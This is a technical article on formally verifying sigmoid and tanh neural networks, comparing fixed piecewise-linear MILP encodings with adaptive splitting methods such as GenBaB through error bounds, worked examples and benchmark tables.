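Mₗ is the steepest slope of the activations in layer l, and ‖Wᵣ‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron of layer r. As in the error theorem of Schwartz and colleagues, the product can grow exponentially with depth. To compensate, constant steps must narrow by a factor equal to the product, while sloping pieces need to narrow only by its square root.

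"Asymptotically complete" means that whenever the true margin m is not zero, sufficiently narrow pieces give a definite answer, whether or not the network is robust. Li and colleagues guarantee this for pieces of width Δ < |m|/(2C). In the two-neuron network, m is 0.0497 and C is 2, so the guarantee applies to pieces narrower than 0.0124, or about 970 in total. But 300 pieces of width 0.04 are enough, because they give a maximum of about 0.348.

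The claim does not cover a margin of exactly zero or limit the solving time. The user also cannot choose the number of pieces from it, because the required width depends on the margin, which the verifier is meant to determine. The refinement loop with sloping lines ends under the same condition, so the property is not specific to constant steps.

The guarantee also assumes that the solver finds the true minimum. An Ising machine is a heuristic solver, and Li and colleagues caution that numerical drift and imperfect solutions can occur. If the machine misses the input with the smallest margin, the verifier may declare a vulnerable network robust. In a test on a small flower-classification network with sigmoid activations, the Ising machine found 52 vulnerable samples at one perturbation size, while an exact MILP solver found 53.

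To test how quickly the answers become conclusive, Li and colleagues used a sigmoid network for MNIST with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They checked 100 images at nine perturbation sizes, from one at which 94% of the images were truly robust to one at which only 1% were. As κ rose from 2 to 64, the share of conclusive answers approached 100% at every size. The encodings grew as follows:

| Pieces per neuron | Binaries, one per piece | Binaries, logarithmic | Continuous variables, logarithmic |
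|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 48 | 208 |
| 8 | 384 | 144 | 496 |
| 64 | 3,072 | 288 | 3,184 |

The version with one binary per piece needs only 112 continuous variables at every κ, so the logarithmic encoding uses fewer binaries but more continuous variables. The counts seem low for this network, because 96 hidden neurons with two pieces each should need at least 96 logarithmic binaries, not 48. The table may therefore cover only part of the network.

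### The cost of starting again

Each new run usually repeats work because a standard MILP solver generally builds a new search tree when the model changes. If a refinement only tightens the bounds, every subproblem the solver has already discarded is still safe to discard. GenBaB avoids the repeated work by keeping its open subproblems and refining them in place.

Some refinements do not preserve the earlier conclusions. Halving the width of constant steps keeps the new bounds inside the old ones, but recomputing the best breakpoints for a larger number of pieces may not, because the breakpoints move. Schwartz and colleagues suggest, but do not implement, a loop that would gradually raise the total number of pieces. Their tables of local errors would make each new allocation quick to compute, but with the breakpoints moving, using more pieces could occasionally give a worse output bound.

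Total solving time also depends on how fast the model grows. In the loop with constant steps, the first four runs use 360 pieces in total, slightly fewer than the 384 in the last run. If solving time grows at least in proportion to the number of pieces, doubling the model each time takes at most about twice as long as starting with the right size. Adding one piece at a time keeps the final model smaller but can require many more runs.

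Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying the limit on the number of bounds in the first round, which then grew by half in each later round. No setting was best for both datasets they tested. On ten MNIST problems, raising the initial limit from 10 to 50 reduced the average number of refinement rounds from 2.1 to 0.9, but the loop solved seven problems instead of ten. On ten CIFAR-10 problems, the same change cut the average time from 77 to 38 seconds, and the loop still solved nine.

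If a run reaches its time limit before finding a violation or completing a proof, the verifier has no spurious point to guide targeted refinement. It can still refine uniformly, but that enlarges a model that is already too slow to solve.

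## Size, error and runtime compared

The fixed model of the two-neuron network has 24 pieces, while the adaptive proof of the same property ends with four discarded subproblems. These counts are not directly comparable, because the solver still has to search the fixed model, whereas the four subproblems are the result of a finished search. Both methods search a tree, so a fair comparison needs the number of subproblems, the amount of data in each and the time each takes.

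### Pieces and subproblems

In a fixed-partition MILP, every subproblem contains all the pieces that branching has not yet excluded. An adaptive subproblem has two lines per neuron, regardless of how many splits came before it. For 1,000 tanh neurons with eight pieces each, the MILP starts with 8,000 pieces and the adaptive method with 2,000 lines. The adaptive method's memory use grows with the number of open subproblems, because it must store the intervals for each one.

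The 24-piece MILP can prove the two-neuron property with the same three splits as the adaptive method. Suppose its solver branches on the second neuron at 0, 1 and 0.5, all of which are breakpoints, and carries each limit on z₂ over to z₁. The bounds in the four remaining parts are then:

| Interval for z₂ | Adaptive method, new lines | MILP, fixed pieces |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 0] | 0.267 | 0.285 |
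| [0, 0.5] | 0.301 | 0.322 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.312 | 0.316 |
| [1, 2] | 0.202 | 0.206 |

All eight bounds are below 0.35, so either method can finish with four parts. The adaptive bounds are slightly tighter. They can never be looser if both methods make the same splits and the adaptive method finds the best lines, because the convex hull of the pieces contains the convex hull of the curve.

This still does not show which method runs faster. A MILP solver may branch elsewhere, or it may need fewer subproblems because it adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation. Each of its subproblems requires solving a linear program, while each adaptive subproblem requires finding good lines and substituting them backwards. On a network this small, starting the software could take longer than either search.

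### Exponential growth in both trees

A model that grows in proportion to the number of neurons can still have an exponentially large search tree. An example is a network that adds the outputs of N copies of the two-neuron network, each with its own input between −2 and 2. A fixed partition with 24 pieces per copy, or 24N in total, is accurate enough to prove that the sum stays below 0.35N.

Each of the 2ᴺ inputs at which every xᵢ is either 0 or 2 must belong to some discarded subproblem. In such a subproblem, a copy whose interval still contains both 0 and 2 has a bound of at least 0.549, the value for [0, 2] in the adaptive proof. Every other copy has a bound of at least 0, because its real output is 0 at x = 0 and 0.035 at x = 2. If j copies have intervals containing both values, the total bound is at least 0.549j, so it can be below 0.35N only if j is less than about 0.64N.

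That subproblem covers at most 2ʲ of the 2ᴺ inputs, so a proof needs at least 2ᴺ⁻ʲ subproblems. For ten copies the minimum is 16, but for a hundred it is 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. The argument applies to both adaptive splitting and MILP branching at fixed breakpoints, since neither has a tighter relaxation than the convex hulls of the curves. A solver that detects the copies' independence could avoid this growth by maximising each one separately. In an ordinary network the neurons share inputs, so this shortcut is rarely available.

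A balanced splitting tree with a million leaves has only about 20 splits on each branch. In a network with 1,000 neurons, at least 980 therefore keep their original lines in any subproblem, unless splits on other neurons tighten them. If a proof needs tighter bounds on hundreds of neurons at once, a million subproblems are not enough.

Adaptive splitting works well when most neurons contribute little looseness. Suppose a hundred tanh neurons have output weights of 0.1 and intervals 0.1 wide that exclude the inflection point. A secant and a midpoint tangent bound each curve to within 0.001, so the hundred neurons loosen the output bound by less than 0.01. The verifier can leave them all unsplit and split only the few others that have wide intervals or large weights.

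A uniform partition with eight pieces per neuron would use 800 pieces for these 100 neurons. Allocating pieces according to each neuron's sensitivity, as Schwartz and colleagues do, would avoid most of the unneeded pieces. It would help less with a neuron that matters in only one part of the input region, because a fixed partition applies to the whole region.

### The remaining error

During a search, the proved bound on the whole network is the highest bound among the parts that cover the input range. Adaptive splitting lowers it as follows in the two-neuron network:

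| Number of splits | Proved upper bound | Excess over the true maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.684 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.382 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.304 | 0.004 |

The MILP solver also starts with a loose bound and tightens it by branching, and a user who stops it early still gets a valid bound. With the 24-piece model, however, the bound can never fall below 0.322. The user sets this limit by choosing the partition, usually without knowing how much accuracy the property requires.

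Adaptive splitting has no such floor apart from rounding errors, but it does not guarantee how fast the bound will fall. A large network may need many splits before the highest bound changes noticeably. A verifier that reaches its time limit with a bound of 0.40 has not proved the property, even if another day of splitting would have done so.

### Where the time goes

Running time is the setup time plus the total time for all subproblems. Both methods begin by computing pre-activation intervals. The fixed method then chooses breakpoints, builds the MILP and runs presolve, in which the solver tries to simplify the model before searching it. An adaptive verifier may prepare a table of split points. Shi and colleagues needed less than a minute to do this for sigmoid or tanh, but 761 seconds for an LSTM, a recurrent network that also multiplies the outputs of such functions.

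Recomputing intervals after a split and tightening a MILP encoding both slow down each subproblem but may reduce the number needed. Comparing only the number of subproblems would therefore favour methods that do this extra work, while comparing subproblems solved per second would favour methods that skip it.

Setup time matters less when one network has many properties to verify. If a method takes S seconds to prepare and t seconds per query, Q queries take S + Qt seconds. A long preparation saves time overall only if it reduces t, and only for the part of the work that the queries can share. Changing the input range or property normally requires a new search.

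### OVERT against dReal

The largest runtime advantage for fixed bounds comes from OVERT. Sidrane and colleagues compared it with dReal, a tool for solving nonlinear constraints over the real numbers. dReal narrows each variable's interval as far as the constraints allow, splits an interval when narrowing no longer helps, and repeats. This is a form of adaptive splitting, but it does not use the bound propagation of a neural network verifier such as GenBaB.

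| Problem | OVERT, feasibility queries | dReal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum S1, 25 steps | 77 s | no answer in 12 hours | over 560 |
| TORA T1, 15 steps | 79 s | 12,655 s | 160 |

These ratios are weak evidence about sigmoid or tanh networks, since both controllers use ReLUs. The pendulum problem contains 1,250 ReLUs and 25 sines over 25 steps, and TORA contains 1,125 ReLUs and 15 sines over 15 steps. The smooth functions are all in the dynamics, so most of the search probably goes to deciding which ReLUs are active. OVERT encodes those decisions exactly with binary variables, and that encoding does not depend on how it bounds the sine.

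The tools also differ in purpose. dReal is not designed for systems that evolve in steps, so Sidrane and colleagues had to write a wrapper that translates each problem into a format it can read. They conclude that general-purpose nonlinear tools do not scale to neural networks and that specialised ones are necessary. The results support this conclusion much better than they support choosing fixed partitions over adaptive splitting.

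The solver affects runtime even when the bounds are fixed. Sidrane and colleagues built their first prototype on Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, and found the mixed-integer version faster. In the iSAT experiments by Grundt and colleagues, which did use sigmoid networks, approximating the sigmoid in advance performed worst. The ranking of fixed bounds and adaptive splitting may therefore depend as much on the solver as on the method.

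### One solver, both treatments

Gurobi, the commercial solver that OVERT uses, allows a cleaner test because users can run the same model and change only how the solver treats the smooth functions. Before version 11.0, Gurobi always replaced function constraints such as y = tanh(x) with piecewise-linear ones. Since then, users have been able to choose a dynamic treatment instead. *FuncNonlinear*, a page from an older Gurobi manual, describes this setting and lists the static piecewise-linear treatment as the default.

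The dynamic treatment, known as spatial branch-and-bound, is adaptive splitting with a linear program in place of back-substitution.

Gurobi has since changed its recommendation. *Nonlinear Constraints*, a chapter of its manual, lists the static treatment as deprecated since version 13.0. According to the chapter, the dynamic treatment is usually better, especially for accurate solutions, but its search tree may be considerably larger. The chapter adds that the static treatment may be faster in some cases if the user does not need much accuracy.

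Bonami, in *Student Enrollment and Non-Linear options*, ran one small problem both ways, using a beta release of version 11. A college has $20,000 in scholarships to divide among 100 admitted students, at most $2,500 each. A sigmoid of each student's scholarship, grades and test score predicts the student's chance of enrolling, and the solver maximises expected enrolment. The problem resembles a single layer of 100 sigmoid neurons linked by a shared budget.

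| | Static, default accuracy | Dynamic | Static, error limit 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presolve time | 0.02 s | under 0.01 s | 658 s |
| Variables after presolve | 1,326 | 153 | 1,516,093 |
| Subproblems explored | 5 | 573 | 23 |
| Simplex iterations | 433 | 7,324 | 15,547 |
| Total time | 0.10 s | 0.14 s | 705 s |
| Best solution found | 57.5253 | 57.5343 | 57.5358 |
| Proved upper bound | 57.5267 | 57.5395 | 57.5358 |

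The number of subproblems alone can be a misleading guide to runtime. The dynamic run explored more than a hundred times as many subproblems as the default static run but took only 0.04 seconds longer. Its subproblems averaged about 13 simplex iterations each, against 87 for the default static run. The accurate static run also had a small search tree, and it spent almost all its time in presolve.

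The default static run also gave a false upper bound of 57.5267 expected enrolments. The dynamic run found a division of the money that achieves 57.5343. A verifier relying on the static result would have wrongly concluded that the maximum is below 57.53.

The error arises because the default approximation is not a relaxation, so it can exclude real solutions. Gurobi's manual gives the example of y = 2x − 1 and y = x², which meet only at (1, 1). With breakpoints at 0.9 and 1.1, the approximation to x² is 1.01 at x = 1, and the solver reports that the model is infeasible. A verifier that searches for violations would take this result as proof that the property holds, so the error could lead it to accept a false property. The manual also describes a setting that places the approximation entirely above or entirely below the function. A verifier would need both an upper and a lower approximation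 for every neuron.

The dynamic treatment also has a tolerance. In another example from the manual, an error of 10⁻⁶ in one intermediate variable changes a formula's final value by almost 0.1. Deep networks can amplify errors in the same way, so a counterexample from the dynamic treatment also needs to be checked in the real network.

The 705-second run makes fixed partitions look worse than they need to. Gurobi added about 21,000 variables for each sigmoid that remained after presolve, but by the formula for optimal piece widths, about 850 secants can approximate the whole sigmoid to within 10⁻⁶. Few verification problems need even that accuracy; the two-neuron proof worked with a local error of 0.024. Bonami's demonstration also covers only one problem, with one layer of sigmoids, run on a laptop, and the two fast runs differ by only 0.04 seconds, which is too little to rank them.

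### Comparisons from optimisation, and a missing experiment

Optimisation researchers have compared the two approaches on other functions. *Sequence of Polyhedral Relaxations for Nonlinear Univariate Functions* (2020) describes MILP-based methods as comparable to leading spatial branch-and-bound solvers, such as BARON, on certain classes of problem, including polynomial optimisation. It also notes that BARON and similar solvers did not then support many trigonometric and hyperbolic functions, which would have ruled out a direct test on tanh.

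*Building Formulations for Piecewise Linear Relaxations of Nonlinear Functions* comes closer to verification because it encloses sines, cosines and exponentials between piecewise-linear bounds. It compares these relaxations, solved with Gurobi, with the nonlinear solver SCIP, so any difference in runtime reflects the change of solver as well as the change of method. *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constraint Quadratic Programming* (2023) avoids most of this problem by using Gurobi both to solve fixed relaxations of several sizes and as a spatial branch-and-bound solver. However, its test problems are quadratic, and quadratics don't flatten out as sigmoid and tanh do.

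No published experiment appears to compare a fixed-partition MILP with a verifier like GenBaB on the same sigmoid or tanh network. Shi and colleagues do not include a fixed-partition MILP in their main experiments. Schwartz and colleagues do not test GenBaB. They argue that it cannot handle their networks as it stands because it relies on a library of known activation functions, and they leave further benchmarks to future work.

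The closest result to a direct comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that fine bounds on every sigmoid were much slower than a refinement loop. However, a refinement loop differs from splitting intervals during the search. A controlled test would give fixed bounds and adaptive splitting the same pre-activation intervals, properties and hardware, and would measure setup and search time separately.

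### The case for fixed bounds

Schwartz and colleagues recommend reusing one approximation for robustness tests, which check many inputs on the same network. But the approximation has to cover every input that may be tested, which makes it less accurate for each one.

Suppose a tanh neuron's pre-activation can lie anywhere in [−4, 4] over all the test images, but only in [0.9, 1.1] for the current image. On the narrow interval, one upper and one lower line stay within 0.0035 of the curve. A reusable partition of [−4, 4] needs about 20 optimally placed pieces to achieve the same error everywhere. Computing new lines is easy in an ordinary tanh network because every neuron has the same curve. Reuse helps more with learned activation functions, where finding each function's breakpoints takes considerable work.

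A MILP can include yes-or-no decisions and any linear relation between variables, such as a limit on the sum of two inputs. OVERT uses such relations to join ten time steps into one model. A bound-propagation verifier has to add each relation separately, usually through a Lagrange multiplier, and may lose accuracy if it leaves one out.

Adaptive verifiers can handle fairly complicated systems. Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on a network that plans the output of electric power plants, together with equations that check whether the plan is physically possible. The combined model contains ReLUs, sigmoids, sines, squares and products. A search found a counterexample for one of the 23 problems, and GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting.

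MILP solvers have had decades of work on presolve, cutting planes and branching rules, which a verifier can use without reimplementing them. This is still a good reason to use a commercial solver, but it is no longer a reason to fix the breakpoints in advance, because Gurobi now offers spatial branching for sigmoid and tanh and recommends it over static pieces.

### The case for splitting

On a wide interval, a single pair of lines is loose and a fixed partition may need many pieces. A sine needs ten times as many pieces over ten periods as over one. Sigmoid and tanh need only a few more pieces however wide the interval is, so wide intervals are a much weaker reason to use splitting for them. Wide intervals can also make splitting less effective, which may be why it added no proofs on two of the MNIST networks.

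If the gap between the true maximum and the threshold becomes a hundred times smaller, a fixed partition with equal pieces needs about ten times as many pieces. Adaptive splitting needs intervals one-tenth as wide, but only near the maximum. Three or four more halvings reach that width, and in a network with one input, each halving leaves only a few subproblems open.

The difference shrinks if the MILP uses a logarithmic encoding, because ten times as many pieces then add only three or four binary variables per neuron. The number of continuous variables still grows tenfold, though a refinement loop can limit that growth. With many inputs, adaptive splitting may have to divide the region around the maximum in many directions, which again leads to exponential growth.

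GenBaB's batches suit a GPU because back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications. OVERT's experiments ran on a machine with 28 processor cores, so their absolute times would not be comparable with GenBaB's. GenBaB's hardware advantage may not last, since Schwartz and colleagues already solve their MILPs with a GPU-accelerated version of Gurobi, though their largest network still exceeded the time limit.

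In a balanced tree, bounding subproblems twice as fast also allows only one more split on every branch in the same time, and a thousandfold speedup allows about ten. If a proof needs 40 splits on each branch, choosing better neurons to split will help more than a faster processor. This agrees with GenBaB's results, where the rule for choosing neurons accounted for most of the additional proofs.
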